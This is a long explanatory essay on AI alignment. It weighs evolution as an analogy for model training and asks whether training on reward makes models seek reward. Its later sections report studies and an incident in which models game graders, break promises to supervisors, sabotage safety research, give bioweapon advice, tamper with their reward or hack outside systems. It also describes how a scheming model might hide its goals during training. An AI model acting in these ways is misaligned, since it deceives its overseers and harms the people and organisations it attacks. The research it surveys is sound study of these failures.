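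This is a strong reply to the claim that a value can't belong to an agent if it arose to serve someone else. A more careful objection concerns how the agent acquired the value. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele describes two professors, Ann and Beth. Ann works constantly because, having thought about her life, she values work above everything else. Beth has other interests until her dean hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values. Beth now endorses her new life as sincerely as Ann does, but Mele argues that she is not autonomous in the same way, because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to control what she valued.

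Philosophers who follow Harry Frankfurt care more about whether a person endorses their desires now than about where the desires came from. On that view, Beth's love of work may be as much her own as Ann's. Mele's example makes this hard to accept, but the wrong seems to be that the dean overrode values Beth already had. Belyaev did not override the values of a tame fox pup, which never had wilder ones, and evolution did not override those of a child who loves its parents.

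Language models are harder to classify. Developers first train a network to predict text, which enables it to imitate many characters with different values. Further training makes one character much more consistent. It is unclear whether this overrides an existing agent's values or creates a new agent with no earlier values to override. If a developer retrained a model that already had stable preferences and objected to the change, the case would be more like Beth's. The developer might still have good reasons, for instance if the model had learned to flatter people who needed honest advice.

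## How far evolution resembles machine training

Belyaev wanted tame foxes and got them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect the developers of very capable AI to be less successful. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes its main example from human evolution.

### The argument from evolution

For hundreds of millions of years, natural selection favoured those of our ancestors that left more descendants. Yet people don't make leaving more descendants their goal, even when they know that selection favoured it, and they invented contraception. If so much selection failed to produce minds that care about what it selected for, training a model to do what people want may not make it care about what they want either.

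*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, applies Yudkowsky's earlier explanation to squirrels, which evolved an urge to hide nuts long before any squirrel could plan for winter. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, to strengthen whatever mechanism most easily improves the score, whether or not the developers intended it.

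The training data may also fit more than one goal. A model that helps people and one that gets people to say it is helpful earn the same reward whenever people judge correctly. Yudkowsky and Soares think the flattery of recent chatbots resembles the squirrel's urge.

Greater ability then makes it possible to satisfy the urge without serving its original use, as happened when people learned to make sweets. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2025), paraphrases Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that it would have been very hard to predict that people would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception. They expect a superintelligent AI to want something equally hard to foresee, and to wipe out humanity as a side effect of getting it.

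Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, separates two easily confused claims. The first is that people regularly give up some fitness for other things they value, which few would deny. The second is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness. Most of the dispute is about what the human case implies about AI.

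### What each process changes

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. For each batch of examples, gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the score, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that improves it. In evolution, mutations occur at random rather than in a calculated direction, and they tend to become more common if their carriers leave more offspring.

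| | Natural selection | Gradient training | One person's learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes, which affect how a brain grows and learns | Every weight in the network | Connections in the brain |
| How often | Once a generation | After every batch of examples | Many times a minute |
| What guides the change | Which individuals leave offspring | A score, and the effect of each weight on it | Built-in rewards and errors of prediction |
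| What carries over | Genes, and some learning through culture | The updated weights | Whatever the person retains |
| Who can inspect and correct the result | Nobody | The developer | Parents and others, to some extent |

Evolution and machine training also differ in how much information they can store. The human genome has about 3 billion bases of four possible kinds, which comes to 750 megabytes, according to *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of the supplement. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 810 gigabytes, about a thousand times as much as the genome.

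Selection also adds information slowly. If a couple has eight children and two of them reproduce, selection has kept a quarter of the children, which adds about 2 bits. At that rate, a million years of 20-year generations would add 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes. Sexual reproduction may allow a higher rate, because it combines useful genes from different families. Gradient descent adds far more information to a model in a thousand batches of text than selection adds to a genome in a thousand generations.

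The difference in capacity between genomes and neural networks supports arguments on both sides. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human ancestors needed to look honest before they were clever enough to know when a lie was safe. Genes could not encode complete instructions for when to lie, so really caring about honesty was a simple way to look honest. A network can store a huge number of separate conversational patterns, so it could learn to look honest without caring about honesty.

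*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, a reply to the book, draws the opposite lesson. No gene represents the idea of reproductive fitness, but a language model can explain fitness, or human welfare, in detail. Training can therefore connect such an idea to the model's behavior, which evolution could not do. The reply accepts that understanding an idea does not guarantee acting on it. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point when they remark that nobody has to get drunk to predict what a drunk person will say. A model that can represent more ideas has more goals it could learn, but this capacity doesn't determine which one it will learn.

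The greatest practical difference is that developers can inspect a trained model and change it. A summary of Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* gives the example that evolution could not penalize a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, whereas developers can penalize a model for unwanted behaviour. They can also stop a training run, go back to an earlier copy or test the model in invented situations. But they can correct only the faults they find, and OpenAI's checks did not catch GPT-4o's sycophancy before release. Some tests are also hard to make realistic, such as tests of whether a model would resist retraining if it really could.

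*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* compares training to dog breeding, because developers choose both the training environment and the reward. Most dog breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and the main exceptions were bred for aggression. Gradient descent should be more precise than breeding, since it doesn't depend on lucky mutations. Even so, a superintelligent dog might not be safe, because it might replace people with owners who loved it more and played with it longer.

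### Was fitness ever the target?

The writer Kaj Sotala disputes the premise that evolution optimized people for fitness, arguing that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time. When soot blackened trees in industrial England, dark peppered moths became common because birds overlooked them, and when the air grew cleaner, pale moths returned. If a breeder kept the palest moths, the genes for paleness would have the highest fitness by definition, but the breeder would be aiming for pale moths rather than fitness.

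On this view, selection favoured people who wanted sex and children, cared for their children, and wanted many other things. People still have these desires. They also limited family size long before modern contraception, sometimes by infanticide, so a preference for fewer children in some circumstances is not new. Sotala tentatively concludes that the human case suggests an AI would keep the values it was trained to have.

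However, each moth colour spread when it helped moths survive and reproduce, so anyone who knew this could have predicted both changes. In the breeder's case, the breeder's taste predicts the result. When a program learns Go by playing against itself, tricks that beat weak opponents also stop working against strong ones, but winning remains the measure throughout. Similarly, reproductive success is a good description of what natural selection keeps, even though the traits that achieve it vary.

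Sotala is right that no ancestor received a consistent signal in favour of fitness itself. Humans are therefore poor evidence about a learner that is always rewarded for one thing it can recognize. But the argument from evolution doesn't depend on fitness having been a target. People kept their liking for sugar even as its usual effect on their health changed from good to bad, so a designer who had wanted the good effect would no longer get it.

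### Why human abilities grew so quickly

The AI researcher Quintin Pope makes the broadest objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI suddenly becomes much more capable in many areas and the methods that kept it well behaved stop working. People who expect it often point out that human abilities grew enormously in a very short time by evolution's standards.

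Pope attributes this growth to learning being faster than evolution. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. In Pope's account, what each generation of other animals learns dies with it. Once people could pass on even one ten-thousandth of their learning through culture, knowledge built up about 100,000 times faster than evolution could add to it.

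AI developers have no comparable reserve to release, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large network, and they keep what it learns. To repeat what happened to humans, Pope argues, they would have to:

- build a learner whose own objective makes no mention of human values;
- give it about a billion times more optimization than the process that built it;
- let it run without supervision.

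Pope compares this to a car company that fits landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other companies have nothing to learn from them.

Pope separately argues about values that each person born today starts with a new brain and learns in the modern world from the beginning, unlike an ancestral human who has moved to a new environment. Comparing ancient and modern behaviour therefore compares two training runs, and doesn't show how one trained system would behave in unfamiliar circumstances.

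*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls Pope's account of evolutionary history misleading. Other animals do pass on some of what they learn. Some monkeys, for example, came to fear snakes by watching a frightened monkey. So the change in humans must have been one of degree, and its cause is less certain than Pope suggests.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, because it excludes any case whose mechanism is understood and doesn't apply directly to AI. Pope replies that two situations can look alike but have completely different causes, and that the outcome of one is then no evidence about the other.

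Pope's rule is reasonable, but it works better for the growth of abilities than for values. AI training does lack the billionfold difference in speed. But it shares with evolution one cause of the mismatch between fitness and human values, because both act on behaviour, and different motives can produce the same behaviour.

The argument about separate training runs is also too strong. Many of the women who began taking the contraceptive pill when it went on sale in 1960 had grown up without it. They already had their desires, and the pill changed how many children those desires led to, so this is a case of one trained system in new circumstances. However, it shows desires separating from reproduction, not from whatever had been rewarding in those women's lives.

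AI has also changed since Pope wrote. Models now reason at length before they answer, and what they work out early in a task can guide what they do later, with no change to their weights. This restores some of the within-lifetime learning that Pope found missing in AI. But a model doesn't lose its training after each task, and developers can read its written reasoning, whereas nothing in evolution could read anyone's thoughts.

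### Learning within a life as the closer comparison

Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, matches the parts differently. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can learn to do any intellectual work that people can.) Byrnes compares evolution to the engineers, the human genome to the program they write, a person's lifetime of learning to training, and the adult to the trained model.

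Byrnes argues that an automated search is useful for designing things that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write, such as a procedure for recognizing trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on fairly simple principles, and a single trial can take weeks on a supercomputer. Byrnes therefore expects people to write the learning algorithm and choose its rewards. He also expects an AGI to keep learning while it works, as people do.

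Language models fit this description only in part. People wrote their learning algorithm, but gradient descent produced the procedures inside the network, and researchers only partly understand those procedures. A trained model can also solve unfamiliar problems without any change to its weights. In this respect, training a language model is more like the evolution of a brain than Byrnes's comparison suggests.

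Byrnes later traced the disagreement to a question about human psychology, in an answer to CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023). He thinks evolution mostly designed a way of learning and its rewards. Psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby give learning within a lifetime a smaller role, and Byrnes places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to their view. If genes specify most human motives in detail, evolution made human values, but if people learn most of their values, the brain's built-in rewards are the closer counterpart to an AI's reward function.

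Alex Turner, who has worked with Pope, concludes that AI researchers should study how people come to care about things. Some people care deeply about animals that can do nothing for them, so some process must produce this concern. Turner argues that researchers need not repeat evolution to make use of that process, just as the Wright brothers did not have to re-evolve birds to build an aeroplane. Researchers can also observe the process today in billions of people, whereas human evolution happened once and left little record of what it selected for.

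Pope gives another reason to prefer this comparison. No early human had the idea of genetic fitness, so none could value it, and selection could not favour those who did. People already have ideas of dogs and friends when they find them rewarding, and they come to value such things. A language model similarly acquires the idea of human welfare from text before developers start to reward its behaviour. This is a good reason to expect training to do better than evolution did, though the model also has ideas of approval and reward and might come to value those instead.

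Humans also learn to value things other than reward itself, as with a mother who would refuse a drug that gave her the same pleasure without her child. Turner and Pope find this encouraging because people keep caring about the things they learned to love. It should encourage a developer only if the model has learned the right values.

The comparison with people also has limits. A snake with human intelligence would probably not learn human values by growing up in a human family, because its brain would reward different things. People also need each other and have roughly similar powers, which may be part of why they learn to get along. Developers can leave out the rewards that people get from bullying or cheating, but they also have to find substitutes for the rewards that make people enjoy company and feel sympathy.

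### Desires that have lasted

Evolution looks more successful when judged by particular desires. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight accepts that selection favours only reproduction, but argues that considering other aims can still provide evidence. If selection made people avoid the smell of rot only because this helped them reproduce, it could presumably have produced that aversion at least as well if it had favoured avoiding rot and nothing else.

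An argument of this kind can prove too much. People today spend hours watching short videos on their phones, but it would be silly to praise evolution for aligning them with that goal. As dynomight puts it, this "paints the target around the arrow". To avoid the problem, dynomight takes a list of aims from psychologists who chose them for their connection with reproduction, and scores how strongly modern people still pursue each one:

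| Aim | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Food, warmth and other bodily needs | 9.5 |
| Safety | 9 |
| Friends and family | 6 |
| Status | 10 |
| Finding a partner | 8 |
| Keeping a partner | 8 |
| Looking after children | 7 |

The average is 8.2. Dynomight admits the numbers are made up, so they only illustrate the argument. The list may also favour evolution, because psychologists drew it up by studying people who still have these desires.

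The aims on the list also differ in how well they test evolution. Rotten food is still dangerous, so disgust at it doesn't show whether an aim persists after it stops being useful. Status is a better test, because it probably helped ancestral people have more surviving children and may no longer do so, yet people want it as much as ever. Whether a designer would be pleased with this result depends on whether they wanted people to seek status for its own sake or only as a means to more descendants.

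Sperm donation shows how large the second kind of failure can be. A Dutch man who donated repeatedly may have about 1,000 biological children, far more than almost anyone could have in the usual way, yet few men want to do the same. But many people go through difficult fertility treatment to have a child, and birth control has not ended human reproduction. dynomight partly credits culture, since parents often raise their children to want families. An AI might have no similar influence keeping it to the developer's goal, and ideas that spread among AIs could promote their own spread over that goal.

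These lasting desires are successes only if the designer wanted them for their own sake. They suggest that training can make a learner care, lastingly, about something specific that it can recognize. The designer still has to choose a set of concerns that will serve the real objective in circumstances nobody has foreseen.

### Which conclusions need a close resemblance

Evolution selected people for fitness without making them value it, and this one case is enough to show that selecting agents by a measure need not make them value that measure. This holds even though genes are not weights and generations are slower than batches. It is therefore a mistake to infer that a model must want to help people because its training rewarded helpful answers. One case doesn't show how often such an inference would be wrong.

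We can conclude that a model's values will *probably* differ from its developers' objective only if we have reason to think that the causes at work in evolution also operate in training. The rewards would have to fit several motives, the unintended motives would have to be easier to learn, and the model would later have to meet situations in which the motives lead to different behavior. Researchers can test all of this on actual models, and good tests are better evidence than any comparison with evolved animals.

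The prediction that almost everything people value will be lost also requires that the difference in values be large, that developers miss it or fail to correct it, and that the AI have enough power to act on it. Human evolution is a weak guide here, because our ancestors had no idea of fitness and nobody was checking the results. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves advise care with biological analogies, and doubt that evolution would produce human values again if it started over from jellyfish. This unpredictability alarms them because they think most possible goals leave no place for people. But developers train models on human writing and reward behaviour that people like, which makes some goals much more likely than others.

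A sudden leap in AI ability like the one in human history would require the closest resemblance of all between training and evolution, including a vast amount of learning that had been going to waste. Pope allows that AI could still improve very quickly, for example if AIs took over much of AI research. How quickly would depend on how research works, and human history offers little help in estimating that.

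## What training on reward leads a model to want

A language model in training usually doesn't see its reward, whereas a monkey tastes the fig that its brain rewards. The model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and the training program uses the score to adjust the model's weights. What the model comes to want depends on what these adjustments strengthen.

### What a reward changes

Many methods for training language models on reward build on one rule, the policy gradient:

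$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the reward, $b$ is the average reward for comparable answers, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make the answer more likely. The update therefore makes an answer that scores above average more likely, mainly by changing whatever computation produced it. The update does not depend on whether the designer would have approved of that computation.

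Two computations that lead to the same action can both grow stronger. Suppose a game always puts a coin at the right-hand end of the level. The agent's network has a signal $c$ for the coin's direction, which is 1 when the coin is to the right and −1 when it is to the left. It also has a stronger signal, always equal to 2, for the direction "right" itself. The agent goes right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_c c + 2w_r)}}$$

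and both weights start at zero. Each reward for going right raises $w_r$ by twice as much as $w_c$, because its signal is twice as strong. By the time the agent goes right 99 per cent of the time, $w_c$ is about 0.92 and $w_r$ about 1.84. If the designer now moves the coin to the left, the agent still goes right 94 per cent of the time. It has learned a little about coins and a lot about going right, though every reward it received was for reaching a coin.

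### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward strengthens the thoughts and habits that led to it, and that these need not be about reward. Someone who goes out for pizza might be thinking that the shop is nearby and that seeing friends will be fun. The first bite is rewarding, so the brain strengthens those thoughts. Someone who had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be might come to care more about reward itself. Garson's R-hedonism is a similar claim about pleasure.

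Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. People who expect training to produce such agents often point out that training selects for high reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, training also favours agents that want to reach red objects. Turner also cites evolution as a counterexample to the argument from selection.

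Turner also expects a clever agent to avoid becoming a reward optimizer. Suppose a robot has learned to care about putting rubbish away, and discovers a button that delivers reward. It can foresee that pressing the button would strengthen its habit of pressing buttons and leave the rubbish on the floor, so its current values give it a reason not to press the button.

This is a good argument against assuming that reward must become the goal, but it has important limits. Turner addressed methods that adjust a policy directly, as the rule above does. *When is reward ever the optimization target* notes that the writer Gwern thinks reward is the target of a broad range of other methods. The birds in Sorg's experiments, for instance, compared plans by how much reward each would bring, so they aimed at reward in an ordinary sense.

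The other limit is more important for language models. Turner's robot learns about rubbish long before it learns about reward, but a language model has been trained on text about reinforcement learning, graders and test suites before it receives its first reward. It may therefore already be reasoning about what the grader will reward when it writes a successful answer, and training can strengthen that reasoning as easily as any other. Turner noted in 2022 that starting from a language model might change the analysis. He now considers reward optimization more likely for this reason, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

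There is evidence that some models think this way. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a version of OpenAI's o3 model that was asked for an odd number and given data showing that the grader rewarded even ones. The model decided to ignore the user and satisfy the grader. The researchers chose this example for its clarity. They also describe an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which shows that the representation had been helping it earn reward.

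### Three motives that earn the same reward

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, set out a way to compare possible motives in December 2025. Their behavioural selection model asks which patterns of thought cause the actions that lead training to keep those same patterns. It represents the answer as a causal graph, which in simplified form is a chain:

*the model's action → the tests pass → the reward is high → training strengthens the motive → the motive influences the deployed model → long-term effects on the world*

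A motive can aim at any point on the chain and still produce the same action. Suppose a coding task has a faulty test that only a cheating answer can pass. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motive that would all lead a model to cheat:

| Motive | Where it aims | Why it cheats on the faulty test |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | At reward, or at having influence after training | A high score is what it wants, or brings it close to what it wants |
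| Scheming | At a long-term effect, such as power over resources | A high score helps it survive training and pursue its real goal later |
| A mixture of narrow drives | At earlier events, such as tests passing and users looking pleased | It has a habit of making tests pass |

A designer could not tell these models apart by their behaviour in training alone, but they would differ in new situations. Suppose developers truthfully offer a model the highest possible score for leaving a task undone, and say that they will withdraw any model that accepts. A model that wants reward on its present task should accept. A schemer should refuse, because withdrawal would end its chance of pursuing its long-term goal. The model with narrow drives might do almost anything, since its drives developed in situations with no such offer.

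Fitness-seekers can also differ in what they want. One might want a high reward for the whole task, and another only the reward that training credits to its present action. These two behave alike when the only reward comes at the end of the task, as is common for language models. A third might want to be the version that people use, even if it has to give up some reward. Many training programs limit how much one update can change an action's probability, often to about 20 per cent. Beyond that limit, a bigger reward doesn't strengthen a motive any further, so a motive to gamble on rare, enormous rewards could lose out to a motive to be strengthened.

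This account leaves out some influences on what an AI will want. An AI that reflects on its goals might revise them, and AIs that work together for long periods might pass motives on to one another, as people do through culture. Motives are also likely to be mixed in practice. Redwood Research expects that an AI mainly seeking reward could have some decent motives too, which might have more influence once it believed training was over.

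### What could favour one motive over another

If all three motives earn the same reward, something else must determine which one develops. One possibility is that many kinds of task strengthen a general motive, while only a few strengthen a narrow one.

For example, suppose a model thinks about the grader in one answer out of 1,000. On a new kind of task, answers that involve this thinking succeed 60 per cent of the time and others 50 per cent. If training favours each kind of answer in proportion to its success, the odds of thinking about the grader rise by a fifth in each round. If the advantage lasts for 20 rounds, until the model has learned the skills specific to the task, the model will then think about the grader in about 4 per cent of its answers. If the habit carries over to a second kind of task, where the model again lacks the specific skills, the share reaches about 60 per cent,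 and after a third it reaches 98 per cent. More varied training could therefore produce a reward-seeker where a single task would not, provided that the habit transfers well and the other skills transfer badly.

A schemer also has a single, general goal, and almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, so many different schemers are possible. But a schemer has to take the extra step of reasoning that it should seek reward only as long as doing so serves its real goal. If that condition never changes what the model does in training, Redwood Research suggests, the reasoning may fade or never develop. A model might start as a schemer, lose its original reason for wanting to survive training, and end up wanting survival for its own sake.

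A simple goal may not make the whole policy simpler, which weakens the argument from simplicity. A model that wants reward must still work out what each grader rewards and how to do the task. Suppose a separate drive for each kind of task takes up 5 units of the model's capacity, while a general desire for reward takes up 50 units, plus 4 for each kind of task to work out what the grader rewards. The general desire then saves capacity only if there are more than 50 kinds of task. If working out what the grader rewards took 5 units instead of 4, it would never save any. For the argument to hold, wanting reward has to help the model find good answers as well as give it a reason to look for them.

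Evolution could not have given early animals the general goal of fitness instead of narrow drives, because they had no idea of fitness. A language model already has the idea of reward, so it can seek fitness in a way a monkey could not. The more a model knows about its graders, the less it needs substitute goals to score well. This fits the conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward function separate from its fitness function.

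### The agent that ran past the coin

Experiments with simple game agents gave early evidence that reward can produce the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent avoids monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They called this goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its skill at the game but used it to pursue a different goal.

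*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. An agent running through a level often hits the coin by accident. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in plain view behind it.

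More varied training largely removes the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level, which was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in the level. In the worked example above, putting the coin on the left in half of the levels would also cancel the agent's preference for going right.

Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, examined a CoinRun agent's internal state and found signs that it did not represent the coin. If so, the agent could not value coins, just as an early animal could not value fitness. Di Langosco and colleagues' agents may have had a slight interest in coins, since they missed them a little less often than an agent that ignored them would have. Either way, the result is a poor guide to language models,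 which usually understand what the designer wants but may still not do it.

### Cheating with and without permission

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of what a language model learns from cheating. The researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real environments that Anthropic had used to develop Claude. According to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*, all the study's measures of misalignment rose sharply when the model learned to cheat. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and produced deliberately weak code for safety research. Nobody had rewarded it for any of this. Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned in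 programming tasks.

The most informative part of the study varied only the instructions the model read before each task. When the instructions allowed cheating, the model still cheated but showed far less of the other misconduct. It showed more of that misconduct when the instructions strictly forbade cheating.

According to the behavioural selection model, rewarding a model for cheating may strengthen different motives depending on its instructions. If the instructions forbid cheating, a model that follows them earns less reward than one that ignores them, so training strengthens whatever makes the model ignore them. If the instructions permit cheating, an obedient model can earn as much as a reward-seeker, so training creates no pressure to replace its obedience.

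Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so the model had to cheat to pass. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time. Without permission to cheat, these models averaged between 0.25 and 0.36 across ten measures of misalignment, one of which tested whether the model would frame a colleague for breaking the law. With permission, they scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. However, the effect may not be universal. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from permission in the models it tested.

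Jose and Stastny also tried to give permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents in which cheating was acceptable because it helped developers find flaws. Afterwards, the model spoke well of cheating and defended it in debate. But when it learned to cheat without explicit permission, it became more misaligned, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55. So a model's stated opinion of an act is a poor guide to what it will learn from being rewarded for it. Jose and Stastny think the documents failed to break an existing association between cheating and bad character, and may have strengthened it. When other documents linked cheating to particular ethical views that it had no earlier connection with, the cheating models did express those views.

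### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The permission experiments show that the same reward can lead to different motives, but they don't directly test whether a model is pursuing reward. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this by changing what a model believed about its grader and observing whether its behaviour changed to match. They wanted to distinguish a model that wants to please its grader from one that wants to help its users.

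They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. For one copy, the grader preferred a certain style of code and users preferred the alternative. For the other copy, these preferences were the other way round. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy uses the style, the model's preference for the grader is

$$R(\text{grader likes it, users don't}) - R(\text{users like it, grader doesn't})$$

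The grader and users must be in conflict because, in earlier trials that changed models' beliefs about only one of them, the models assumed that the other would agree. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method identified the right target in nearly every comparison, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

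They then tested o3 at four points during a training run that rewarded ability and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's preference for the grader grew during the run, while its preferences among users, OpenAI's leaders and European law changed little. In a separate test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

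| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader valued finishing and OpenAI's leaders valued honesty | Broke the promise when these preferences were reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model followed the grader in both cases. Before it read any documents, it broke the promise nearly as often as in the 87 per cent case, which suggests that it had been assuming the grader rewarded finished tasks.

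Learning to cheat had a similar effect on other models. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on tasks that it could pass by editing the tests. On short programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the cheats that these models had learned, so the models seem to have acquired a more general interest in the grader as well as narrow habits.

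This is the best evidence so far that training on reward can produce reward-seeking. It fits poorly with Turner's original claim, and it counts against the idea that the model has only a mixture of narrow drives. But the o3 result comes from a single training run, and the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. The method also can't distinguish a fitness-seeker that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from a schemer that wants it as a means to something else.

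### Models that learned to pursue a score

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew it could cheat. They wanted to see what might happen if a company made little effort to prevent such cheating. In simulations, the model attacked outside companies' computers to steal an answer key, even after describing the computers as real. The version from before this training never made an unauthorized attack. The trained model also gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and was willing to tamper with its own reward function.

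But the model appeared aligned when it saw no grader and could not earn a high score by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond its current task. This is close to what Redwood Research would expect from a model that wants a high reward for the whole task. It is also some evidence against scheming, although a capable schemer would try to leave no such signs. The model in the November 2025 study did sabotage research, so cheating does not always lead to the same motives, but the two studies differed in too many ways for us to say why.

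Smaller models can learn to cheat without such a general desire. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b, to follow a short list of rules that forbade helping with serious harm and cheating on evaluations. They then rewarded it for breaking the rules. The model still learned to cheat on programming tasks, but on written tasks unlike those in training, it cheated less than a model that had received the same rewards for cheating without first learning the rules. This looks more like a narrow drive alongside the old rules than a new goal that replaced them.

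In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests in the form of mathematics problems. When models that had learned the rules gave harmful answers, they argued in their reasoning 92 per cent of the time that the rules did not apply, for example because a homemade knife was only a small weapon. The model without this earlier training did so 34 per cent of the time. The models apparently still gave the rules some weight, since they made excuses for breaking them. It made little difference whether the rules had come with a reason for following them. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of motives, because a model may produce an excuse after it has settled on an answer.

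### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

Similar behaviour appeared outside deliberate experiments in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a shared message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, not stealing answer keys.

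Each agent was supposed to break into a piece of software and retrieve a string of characters as proof. Many of the tasks were impossible because of a mistake. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to generate the string without breaking in. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and they put great effort into learning how to satisfy that check. As METR understands it, no such check existed. An agent that already had the string would have reason to keep working if it wanted a passing score and not just the string.

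Some agents, however, risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. A model that cared only about its own reward would have no obvious reason to do this. They may have wanted the group to succeed, expected to benefit from what it learned, or carried over a habit of cooperation from earlier training. METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. To analyse them, it relied heavily on AI systems that it describes as often unreliable. It studied only agents that had used the message board, so its findings cannot be used to estimate how common these motives were among the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched.

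## Learned reward models and explicit tests for language models

The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked hard to satisfy a check that did not exist. Real graders work in several ways. A developer can train a model to predict which answer people would prefer, write a program that runs code or compares an answer with a key, or write a description of good behaviour and have another model judge whether an answer fits it. Companies often use all of these on the same language model, for different kinds of task.

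### From choices to scores

People are inconsistent when they mark an essay out of ten, and find it easier to choose the better of two. A learned reward model turns such choices into marks. It is usually a language model altered to produce one number, $r$, for each answer. Developers assume that the gap between two scores determines how often people will prefer answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

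If two answers have equal scores, people should prefer each one half the time. If one answer scores 1 point higher, people should prefer it 73 per cent of the time, rising to 88 per cent for a gap of 2 and 95 per cent for a gap of 3. These predictions depend only on the gaps, so adding 10 to every score would not change them.

A program fits the scores by going through the recorded choices and adjusting the reward model to make each one more probable. The less probable the model rated a choice, the larger the adjustment. If A's score is already 3 higher than B's, a choice of A widens the gap by only 0.05 of the largest possible adjustment, while a choice of B narrows it by 0.95. If people choose A 73 per cent of the time, the adjustments cancel out on average when A leads by 1.

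The formula treats disagreement as noise. Suppose 73 people in 100 always want a short answer and the other 27 always want a long one. The reward model will learn the same gap of 1 as it would if every person chose the short answer 73% of the time, and the scores won't show that a minority always wants long answers.

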